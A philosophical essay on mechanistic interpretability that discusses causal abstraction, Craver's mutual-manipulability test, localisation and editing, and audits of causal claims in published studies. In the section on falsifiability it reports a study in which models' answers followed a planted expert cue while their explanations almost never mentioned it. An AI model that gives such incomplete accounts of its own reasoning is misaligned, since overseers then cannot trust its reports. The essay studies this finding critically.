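The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm says more than that it computes a certain function, because many algorithms compute the same one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what has to be true of a network for such a claim to be correct. They treat the network and the algorithm as two structural causal models. First, we may redescribe the network's variables in any way that loses no information, as we did when we replaced h1 and h2 with p and q. We then sort the new variables into groups and match each variable of the algorithm with a group. The network implements the algorithm only if the two agree under interventions:

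τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the network after intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables.

One example is a task for children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One algorithm first works out B1 (whether the first pair matches) and B2 (whether the second does), then checks whether B1 equals B2. In a network, two units can together represent B1, one computing max(0, x1 − x2) and the other max(0, x2 − x1). The two units have equal values exactly when x1 = x2, which is when the first pair matches.

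Now take a circuit that computes B1 but gets the final answer D in a single step from all four pictures, without first computing B2. We can still calculate B2 from B1 and D, since B2 is 1 exactly when B1 and D are equal. If we allow any redescription that loses no information, this circuit also implements the algorithm, and so seems to represent whether the second pair matches, although no part of it computes that. The interventions needed to show this are peculiar, because to change B1 while leaving B2 alone, an experimenter has to overwrite B1 and also rewire D so that it ignores the first pair.

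In this way, a loose mapping admits too many claims about representation. Harding proposed that a state represents a property if it carries information about that property, the system uses that information, and the state could be wrong. Geiger and colleagues find that the peculiar circuit meets all three conditions. The problem is worse when transformations are unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, a network then implements every algorithm that solves its task.

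Geiger and colleagues don't conclude that their definition is wrong. If we want to explain only one fixed behaviour, they are inclined to accept even a strange mapping, because it lets us answer what-if questions correctly and control the system. Usually, though, we also want to predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who uses the algorithm with B1 and B2 should cope if we replace the second pair of pictures with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. We have no reason to expect the same of the peculiar circuit. They therefore suggest stricter mappings for prediction, such as linear ones, and cite experiments in which variables found with linear mappings helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

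This is a good reason to prefer strict mappings, but it makes the choice of algorithm depend partly on which new inputs interest us. If a child could use the algorithm for faces but not for arrows, Geiger and colleagues would say that she represents sameness only within a limited domain.

### One error with several explanations

GPT-4's "Annabeth" has a computational-level explanation from Bayes' rule and another from training. Researchers have also found a possible internal cause of such errors in other models. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied the weights that turn a language model's final state into scores for words. They found a single direction that closely encodes how common each word is. It was absent before training and appeared early on. The model's prediction can then be written as

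P(word) ∝ frequency(word)^λ × L(word),

where L depends on the context and λ measures how far the final state points along that direction.

In the example where the wrong word is 100 times as common, the context favours the right word by 0.9 to 0.02, or 45 to 1. At λ = 1 the wrong word wins by 100 to 45. At λ = 0.8 its frequency advantage shrinks to about 40 to 1, so the right word wins.

Liu and colleagues tested this cause by multiplying λ by 0.65 at every word a small Llama model wrote on 1,536 school maths problems. This intervention removed about one error in seven. In one problem, the model had written a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the host out of its count. With the smaller λ, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and included him. Changes of the same size in a random direction made performance worse. All nine models in a wider test improved at their best setting,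 but the improvement was statistically significant in only two, and picking the best of several settings tends to produce some improvement by chance. The experiment also concerned maths problems and single words, so it doesn't show that this direction causes errors on ciphers.

| Explanation of the error | What-if question it answers |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | What if the model decoded perfectly? |
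| Training | What if the training text had contained different words? |
| Internal direction | What if word frequency had counted for less on this run? |

On Woodward's original theory, the last two explanations are clearly causal. Only part of the first has the kind of necessity Lange describes. Bayes' rule guarantees that an ideal predictor with imperfect decoding will favour common words, but nothing guaranteed that GPT-4 would decode imperfectly.

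A mechanist could say that the Bayesian account was a sketch and that Liu and colleagues have begun to fill it in. They added something, since nobody could have known from Bayes' rule that one direction would have this effect. But the detail doesn't improve our answer about what GPT-4 would have written if the message had been more ordinary. For Rescorla, the model's preference for common words is itself a cause if intervening on it would change the output. Rescaling λ is such an intervention in the models where it works.

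Splitting the final state into a frequency part and a remainder is a strict, linear mapping by Geiger and colleagues' standard. The direction used for the split matches word frequencies, and changing it alters the answers. These two findings support the claim that a model combines a prior with evidence. The formula alone does not, because any state can be split along any direction. The standard is also relevant to GPT-4. If GPT-4 simply moved each letter back 13 places, it should do about equally well on all messages of the same length. The fall in its accuracy from 51 to 13 per cent therefore counts against that algorithm, even though nobody has examined the model's internals.

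These explanations are compatible. Training could have produced the internal direction, and the direction could be how a model comes to roughly follow Bayes' rule. Bokulich (2018) argues in *Searching for Noncausal Explanations in a Sea of Causes* that, in science generally, causal and non-causal explanations of the same phenomenon are compatible.

Two explanations compete when they imply different answers to the same what-if question. One possible explanation for GPT-4's failures at ciphers is that it reads text in tokens, which are chunks of several letters, and so couldn't tell how words were spelled. If so, making a message less probable without changing the number of tokens should have made little difference to its accuracy. McCoy and colleagues made messages less probable by substituting words with the same number of letters and tokens, and accuracy still fell. GPT-4 also correctly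 spelled 99.9 per cent of the 1,000 single-token words they gave it.

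## Whether difference-making is enough for a mechanistic explanation

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, want an explanation to do more than identify causes. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms in terms of entities and their activities. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen later summed up the approach as "explaining why by explaining how". In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich give the example of a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. To explain this, a biologist has to describe how sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, how other neurons pass the signal on, and how the muscles respond.

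A mechanistic explanation must therefore identify real parts, describe what each part does and how they are organised, and link their joint activity to the phenomenon. Wang and colleagues' account of the indirect-object task does all of this for GPT-2 small's attention heads. Someone who only ablated a name mover head and saw the score fall would have found a difference-maker, but would not know what the head does or which other heads it works with.

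### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

Craver proposed a test, known as mutual manipulability, for whether a component belongs to the mechanism behind a phenomenon. It is enough that three conditions hold:

1. The component is part of the system.
2. Some change to the component's activity changes what the system does.
3. Some change to what the system does changes the component's activity.

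To apply the test to a circuit, a researcher first patches or ablates a component and checks whether the output changes. She then changes the prompt so that the model does something different, and checks whether the component's activations change.

Suppose we add units b and d to the two-unit network. Unit b is always 1 and multiplies the output, so y = b·(h1 − 2·h2). Unit d copies h1 but has no outgoing connections.

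| Unit | Changing the unit on input (1,0) | Changing the input from (1,0) to (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | Setting it to 1 lowers y from 1 to −1 | It rises from 0 to 1 |
| b | Setting it to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0 | It stays at 1 |
| d | Setting it to 0 has no effect | It rises from 1 to 2 |

Only h2 passes Craver's test. Unit b resembles a power supply, because the network can't work without it but it carries no information about the inputs. Unit d resembles a brain region that becomes active in a scanner only because it receives signals from the regions that perform the task. So b is a difference-maker, but the test gives us no reason to include it in the mechanism.

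The result depends on which phenomenon we want to explain. A head that registers only that a name should come next would look like b across indirect-object prompts, but it would pass the test if we also used prompts that call for another kind of word.

### Whether anyone can intervene on the phenomenon

Craver intended the changes in his test to be interventions in Woodward's sense. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that the top-down half of the test then fails. Suppose Ψ is the whole activity of detecting exactly one active input, which h1 and h2 carry out together. Ψ supervenes on those units, so it can't change unless at least one of them does. An intervention on Ψ would have to affect h2 only through Ψ. But most mechanists deny that a whole causes its own parts, so anything that changes Ψ must affect the parts by some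 other route, which makes every top-down change fat-handed.

The mechanist therefore faces a dilemma. If no intervention on Ψ exists, nothing passes the test for being part of a mechanism, so mechanisms have no parts. If we insist that the change reaches h2 through Ψ, being part of a mechanism becomes a kind of causation.

Baumgartner and Gebharter's own repair begins by loosening Woodward's definitions, much as Woodward did in response to the exclusion argument. A component can then pass Craver's test, but passing proves little, because a new prompt could be a common cause of separate changes in the phenomenon and the component. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore look for further evidence, which is that nobody can find a way to change the phenomenon without also changing its components. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe this as an inference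 to the best explanation, which is that the phenomenon can't be separated from its components because they constitute it. This is of limited use for networks, because we already know that a layer's units make up its activity and want to know which of them matter.

Craver and colleagues propose a fix that suits networks better. They redescribe the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, such as the touch and the worm's retreat. The top-down experiment then changes the input, which is an ordinary cause of what the components do. A component belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that this reduces the relation between a mechanism and its parts to causal mediation. That may be a loss for a general theory of parts and wholes, but researchers looking for circuits want to find mediators anyway.

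Craver and colleagues also require the top-down and bottom-up experiments to match. In a network, a researcher can match them by patching. If switching on x2 raises h2 from 0 to 1, she sets h2 to 1 directly and checks the effect on y.

Even matched experiments don't settle what counts as a real part. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the diagonal direction between the disconnected and dormant neurons passes both halves of the test, although neither neuron does alone. Whether that direction belongs to the mechanism depends on whether we accept a direction across two neurons as a part.

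### Facts that researchers can edit elsewhere

Difference-making can also be a poor guide to where a network stores information. Causal tracing, a form of patching, locates the activations that carry a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it to choose which layers to change with ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward layer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where such edits work best.

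They tested GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in". They then restored the original activations in a window of five feed-forward layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. Separately, they used ROME to edit one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and measured how much the probability of that answer rose.

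At layer 6, the editing method's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. The study also measured how much of the variation in edit success could be predicted from the layer and from tracing.

| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
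| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone might exaggerate the mismatch. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

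Tracing and editing can identify different locations, as a small example shows. Let y = A + B, with A = x and B = 0·x. When x is 1, only A carries the signal, so tracing identifies A. But changing B's weight from 0 to −1 makes y equal 0 just as effectively as changing A's weight from 1 to 0. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer may similarly override information that has built up in others. In their view, tracing shows where a representation carries the fact during a run, while editing shows where someone can best change the answer. The result therefore undermines the common practice of confirming a location by editing it, but it doesn't refute causal tracing.

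*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthens the case against that practice. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made its answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this kind of edit did much less at 16 random heads. They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these optimized edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and nearly as well as training across all the heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

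As Wang and Veitch describe their method, each edit was applied through the selected head, but its size depended on every head in that layer. The information about truthfulness may therefore have come from the other heads. The experiment still shows that a trained edit can supply what a location lacks. Matched experiments partly guard against this because they give a component only values that it takes on other inputs.

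### Whether what-if information is what explains

In a 2017 essay, Woodward argues against the mechanists that any model is explanatory to the extent that it meets the interventionist requirements, even if it describes no mechanism. His example is a type of network model of how people retrieve a memory from a partial cue. Such models leave out many details about neurons, but he thinks they explain retrieval if they capture the dependencies in the real system.

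Siegel and Craver (2023) answer in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* that Woodward overlooks a difference between two things we might want to explain. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, pV = nRT, helps to explain the pop, because we can use it to work out what the volume would have been at another temperature. This is an *etiological* explanation, which cites earlier causes. But if we ask why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact in symbols, so we need a *constitutive* explanation, which describes what the molecules do.

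In the two-unit network, the rule "y is 1 when exactly one input is on" explains why y is 1 on the input (1,0). To explain why the network follows the rule, we need h1, h2 and their weights. Siegel and Craver make the same point about Rescorla's Bayesian models of perception. Such a model can explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system roughly obeys Bayes' rule.

They also argue that interventionism, as it stands, can't identify which facts belong in a constitutive explanation. Removing a brain region might abolish a kind of memory because neighbouring tissue swells, and stimulating the region might produce memories because the activity spreads to that tissue. Claims about what would happen under these interventions would be true, but they would not help explain how memory works.

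Woodward suggested to them that facts about a mechanism are among the conditions that must hold for a generalisation to be true. They agree, but reply that there are many more such conditions than there are steps between input and output. For example, the rule about y fails if unit b is 0, but b is not one of the steps by which the network computes its answer.

For neural networks, the two sides are closer than they sound. If we know how h1 and h2 respond to the inputs, and how y responds to h1 and h2, we know what the parts do and how they fit together, and all of this is what-if information. A mechanist can fairly reject the idea that one what-if fact, such as a fall in the score after an ablation, amounts to a mechanistic explanation. Someone still has to choose the parts and separate the steps of the computation from the conditions that merely allow it to run.

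### Decomposition, localisation and recomposition

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that researchers can fill the gap by coordinating many methods, as biologists do. They contrast this with applying separate explanation tools to separate questions, which they think can't show how a trained system works as a whole. Their main case is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues studied it in several steps:

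1. They generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron, and grouped the neurons into families by what they responded to.
2. They traced the connections back from the curve detectors to the input. The circuit runs through five layers and has about 50,000 parameters.
3. They considered the rival hypothesis that the neurons detect a few particular curved objects. Tests with artificial images counted against it, because the neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill.
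4. They set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of the original, and found that it responded to images in much the same way.

Kästner and Crook regard the rebuilt circuit as a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The result is good evidence that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, since different mechanisms can produce the same responses, as the two networks for addition modulo 4 do. Support for the claim that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes mostly from the network's original weights, from which the researchers had worked out the algorithm.

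*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) organises such research around three strategies from the new mechanists. Decomposition divides a task into smaller operations, localisation assigns each operation to a part, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. The results from Hase's team and from Wang and Veitch's team challenge localisation the most, because it requires evidence that a part performs an operation, and a successful edit to that part doesn't provide that evidence.

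Rabiza also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism at all. It is a mathematical specification that many kinds of hardware could run, and strict mechanists expect an explanation to include the physical details. Rabiza answers with Piccinini and Craver's idea of a mechanism sketch, which leaves some of those details out. This seems reasonable, since the choice of chip rarely affects which answer a network gives. Rabiza accepts that hardware sometimes matters, as when a self-driving car's image recogniser runs on hardware too slow for the job.

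### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to fill the gap with a definition. They hold that an explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it has four properties:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, and not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
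- **Ontic:** it refers to real entities and not to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could count against it.

An isolated ablation result doesn't meet the demand for a chain without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to be *explanatorily faithful*, meaning its intermediate steps must match the network's activations at each layer. The 16-row lookup table for addition modulo 4 isn't explanatorily faithful to the circular network, because it has no steps that correspond to adding angles.

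Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition assumes that networks already contain explanations, which researchers can extract. They call these "ur-explanations", ideal accounts of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. If the assumption means only that internal causes produce each output, it is true of every network. The network that stores each sum in a separate hidden unit would contain an explanation too, but that explanation would be a list of 16 unrelated facts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some models may memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics.

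The premise is more interesting as a claim about networks that generalise. If we train a network on ten of the 16 sums and it also gets the other six right, it can't have just stored the ten answers, so it has probably picked up some regularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate structure with compressibility, so on their view a short description could capture something in such a network. This is plausible, but the regularity need not come from a single compact mechanism. Rai and colleagues' circuit for naming the first object in a list of boxes largely failed to name the eighth, which suggests that one apparent skill can depend on several mechanisms.

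"Extract" is also misleading, because it suggests that the explanation is already written inside the network. Faithfulness alone would favour a printout of every operation, so to prefer a shorter account we need to decide how much precision to give up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, whose assumptions about features come from the researcher. Researchers who use one are constructing a description, though evidence from the network can still refute it.

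Finally, a network could contain a compact mechanism that no human can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name Explanatory Optimism for the opposite view, that people can understand everything important in such systems. They think the field can succeed only if at least a weak version of this view is true, but they don't argue that it is. Kästner and Crook are hopeful because scientists often invent concepts for unfamiliar systems, and Olah's group borrowed the idea of recurring network motifs from biology. Kästner and Crook treat how far networks divide into understandable parts as an empirical question that researchers can answer only by trying.

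## How the causal claims of published studies have been assessed

Millière and Buckner are among the philosophers who judge interventions on neural networks more favourably. They doubt that the older methods can rule out false hypotheses. A network may score well on a benchmark because it memorised test questions that appeared in its training text. Deep networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. Attention maps are also weak evidence, because researchers can switch off many attention heads without much effect on performance. Unlike probes, interventions can test whether a network uses the information it carries.

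### Harding's conditions for representation

Millière and Buckner rely on three conditions for representation that Harding (2023) proposes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A network's activations must carry information about a property, such as whether a word is a noun, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

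Researchers can use a probe to test whether activations h carry information about a property Z. The amount of information is H(Z) − H(Z | h), our uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once we know h. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than this remaining uncertainty, so an expected loss below H(Z) shows that the activations carry information about Z.

To test whether a network uses some information, a researcher removes it and checks whether performance falls. But nobody knows how the later layers decode the information, so an edit that defeats one probe may leave it in a form they can still decode. Harding therefore requires the edit to reduce the certainty of every accurate probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers. The edit should also leave information about other properties unchanged.

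The misrepresentation condition helps explain mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model from Google, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the activation to encode a noun made BERT classify the sentence as grammatical, this would support the suspicion. *Representation in large language models* omits the condition, and objects that Harding limits how far her explanations generalise by making representation relative to a task. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, find the condition redundant for their own account of belief.

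A 2021 study by Ravfogel and colleagues, which Millière and Buckner describe, tested whether BERT uses information about relative clauses to make verbs agree with their subjects. In the sentence "The author that the critics praise ___ tired", the missing verb should agree with "author", but a model that represents the verb as inside the relative clause might make it agree with "critics". Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from BERT's activations whether a word was inside a relative clause. They then edited the activation at the missing verb to encode "inside" in one test and "outside" in another. If BERT uses this information correctly, the first edit should increase agreement errors and the second should reduce them. Millière and Buckner take this pattern to confirm a causal effect.

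| Condition | Relevant evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Probes can predict whether a word is inside the clause | Whether the network uses the information |
| Use | Edits change agreement in the predicted direction | Whether the edits also changed other properties |
| Misrepresentation | Falsely encoding "inside" causes the matching error | Whether BERT's ordinary errors have the same cause |

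The "outside" edit is relevant to the last question because it reduced errors, which means that it corrected some of BERT's own mistakes. But it could have done this by strengthening a correct signal that was too weak, in which case BERT had not misrepresented anything. A researcher could test this by checking the probes' outputs on sentences that BERT gets wrong without any edit.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

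Even a well-designed intervention may not support everything researchers conclude from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state the assumptions their conclusions depend on. Evidence *identifies* a causal claim if, together with those assumptions, it rules out the alternatives.

They deliberately chose ten prominent papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. One coder answered four questions about each.

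| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | None gives a basis; 2 make explicit causal claims and 8 implicit ones |
| Does the main text state the identification assumptions? | None has a dedicated section; 6 discuss them partly and 4 not at all |
| Is there a test that could refute the claim? | None has a full test; 3 have a partial one and 7 have none |
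| Does a validation score stand in for an identification argument? | Yes in 5, partly in 3, no in 2 |

The two papers that kept validation and identification apart, one of them by Makelov and colleagues, were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Neither coder found a dedicated section on assumptions in any paper. Between 19 and 26 papers used a validation score in place of an identification argument, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

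Lin and Liu regard the absence of dedicated sections as their most robust finding, but it rests on the ten papers that one person coded. The two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show what sections the main text contains. Some of the audit's answers are also debatable. For example, it lists no test that could refute the claim in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object study, although they predicted that repeating "Mary" would cause more errors, and this prediction could have failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their sample can't show how common the problem is. They argue mainly from the principle that anyone who makes a causal claim should state what it assumes.

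### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu summarise their complaint as "Validation is not identification." Suppose, for example, that a researcher studying the two-unit network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, copies h1 from a run on (1,0) into a run on (0,0). The output rises from 0 to 1, a perfect recovery score, and she concludes that h1 signals that exactly one input is on. The score would be the same if h1 counted the active inputs, so it validates both hypotheses but doesn't identify which is correct. Copying h1 from (1,1) into (0,0) distinguishes the two hypotheses. If h1 signalled exactly one active input, it would be 0 on (1,1) and the output would stay at 0. In fact h1 is 2 and the output rises to 2, so the first hypothesis is wrong.

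The researcher needed to run another experiment here rather than make another assumption. Lin and Liu hold that a causal claim is meaningless without conditions for identifying it from observable data. They take this norm from econometrics, where researchers often can't run the experiment they would like. An economist who compares the wages of people who did and didn't take a training course may have to assume that the groups don't differ in other ways that affect wages. A network researcher doesn't need this assumption because she can run the same input with and without an edit, so Lin and Liu's requirement goes too far.

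Most of the assumptions Lin and Liu list for networks still matter when researchers can set every variable. One is that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Researchers can test this, but not for every combination of components and inputs. Another is that the features of a sparse autoencoder can't be broken down into simpler ones. This matters because researchers who can set any variable still have to choose which variables to use. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, which found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

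A researcher who edits a neural network has to assume that the edit changes the variable she names. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that even an identified causal model doesn't guarantee correct predictions about interventions, because someone still has to specify which real actions correspond to interventions in the model. For example, developers could use several training procedures to try to make a language model more honest, and each might also change other traits.

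### Comparing claims with evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions to compare the strength of a paper's claims with that of its evidence. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | Typical method | Wording they assign to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Probing | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
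| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, what change would have made it refuse? | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, a claim had a gap if its wording belonged to a higher level than the method behind it. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 per cent had a gap. Most gaps were of one level, typically where authors had patched activations and then wrote that a component "encodes" something. Gaps of two levels, found in 12.4 per cent of all claims, occurred when, for example, authors trained a probe and made the same kind of claim. Gaps were about as common outside abstracts as in them, so lack of space doesn't explain them.

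A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the initial coding, and seven models then reclassified every claim. Their agreement about the size of the gap was moderate (0.56, where 1 is perfect). People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84 per cent needed no correction. The coding rules favoured finding gaps because they treated hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that depended only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47 per cent. They warn against citing the result as evidence that the studies' findings are unreliable, since they measured how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the experiments were sound.

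The hierarchy also fits networks imperfectly. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is a serious problem in medicine, where nobody can give a patient a drug and then see how the same illness would have gone without it. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and any random choices held fixed, and see what that change would have done on that occasion. Patching still doesn't justify "encodes", which also implies something about what an activation represents, or "the circuit", which implies that no other circuit would produce the same behavior.

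### Stating what would refute a claim

Several authors in 2026 proposed that researchers say in advance what result would count against a mechanistic claim. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks scientists to name at least one further intervention, measurement or other test that could rule a mechanism out whenever they present a model's output as that mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and finds that none is clearly falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

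The most detailed proposal comes from Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, who pairs each positive result with a control that could expose it as misleading. The control should resemble the original intervention as closely as possible but contain no information about the variable under test. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence:

specificity = effect of the intervention − effect of the control.

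Eftekharizadeh applied this to models that explain their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but their explanations almost never mentioned the expert. The models might have ignored the cue when producing the explanation, or used it without mentioning it.

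In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted the cue very accurately (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Editing the explanation run along this direction had a larger effect than editing it along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the cue had named. Eftekharizadeh concluded that the experiment had not established that the explanation used the cue. In a fourth model, one result passed its control, but the edits it compared differed in size.

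This procedure doesn't falsify claims in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. Eftekharizadeh takes a failed control to show only that a claim is "not established", because the model might use the cue through an untested pathway. To refute the claim, a researcher would need a prediction that must hold if the claim is true, as in the patch from (1,1) to (0,0).

### The case for studying behaviour

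Some philosophers think researchers neglect another source of evidence, the behaviour of the whole model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* objects to treating behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals. Researchers need to describe a behaviour carefully before they can look for its mechanism. They can also use unusual cases and patterns of failure to distinguish between possible algorithms. For example, GPT-4 had difficulty with improbable messages, which counted against the idea that it simply shifted each letter.

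Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise work in propositional interpretability, which tries to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Chalmers (2025) uses this term in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The model may believe the first group, or it may only *accept* them, as a lawyer may assume a client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede would therefore change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

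They draw on a similar argument about the brain in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by Krakauer and colleagues (2017). Some electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, so that they don't disrupt each other's sense of location. Scientists had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish. They then watched fish hunt and learned that prey produces much narrower signals. When they tested narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a brain could produce more activity patterns than occur when an animal behaves naturally. Researchers who push neural networks into off-distribution states face the same problem.

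Friedman and Duede's argument works well against attributing beliefs on the basis of probes, but less well against studies like Wang and colleagues', which began with a precisely described behaviour and attributed no beliefs to the model. Behaviour can also leave a causal question open. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, a model that ignored the cue and one that used it silently could write the same explanation, so only an experiment on the activations could distinguish them. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) sensibly suggests using behavioural tests to identify a pattern and mechanistic research to investigate how the model produces it. Friedman and Duede could accept this, since they agree that mechanistic work is worth pursuing but doubt that it will provide the largest part of the explanation.

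### The charge that the programme is misguided

Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the mechanistic programme more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay published by AI Frontiers. They make three main arguments:

- **Complexity:** Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and AI models are also complex systems that we should study through their large-scale patterns.
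- **Compression:** A large model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody is likely to explain its behaviour in a paragraph. A short explanation would leave out the rare cases in which risks often arise.
- **Track record:** Years of work have produced little of lasting value. Some maps of which parts of an image mattered to a network barely changed when researchers randomised its layers. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

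*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the charge of reductionism behind the complexity argument, because mechanistic explanations can cite large-scale parts as well as small ones. Interventionism supports this reply because it allows coarse variables to be causes. For example, a weather front can cause rain even if nobody tracks the molecules.

The compression argument is a convincing reason to doubt that a short explanation could cover everything a model does. But researchers usually want to explain one behaviour at a time, and two equations were enough to describe how a small network adds modulo 4. The worry about rare cases is more serious, since Rai and colleagues found that circuits often failed on variants of the same task.

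The track record provides only mixed evidence against interventions. The image maps showed which inputs seemed important without testing what the network did with them, so their failure supports Millière and Buckner's case for intervening. The result for autoencoders concerns their practical value. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that interpretability is unlikely to beat standard methods at building classifiers when suitable training data is available, and is more likely to help when the data or the oversight of a model's behaviour is limited. Losing to a baseline on a classification task is therefore weak evidence that the research can't explain anything.

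Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which identifies and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. But this method also involves intervening on activations, so it needs the same controls. The direction that Eftekharizadeh tested was such a pattern, and most of its effect remained when the labels were scrambled.

### Wording, design and aim

Joshi and colleagues' pilot concerns wording, and authors could close many of the gaps it found by choosing weaker verbs. Lin and Liu's request that authors state their assumptions also concerns wording, but they want authors to test at least one assumption too, which affects the design of the experiment. Eftekharizadeh's controls concern only design. Friedman and Duede want experiments to cover more situations, but they also question the aim of the research, because they doubt that searching for beliefs inside a model is the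 best way to decide whether to trust it. Hendrycks and Hiscott object mainly to the aim.

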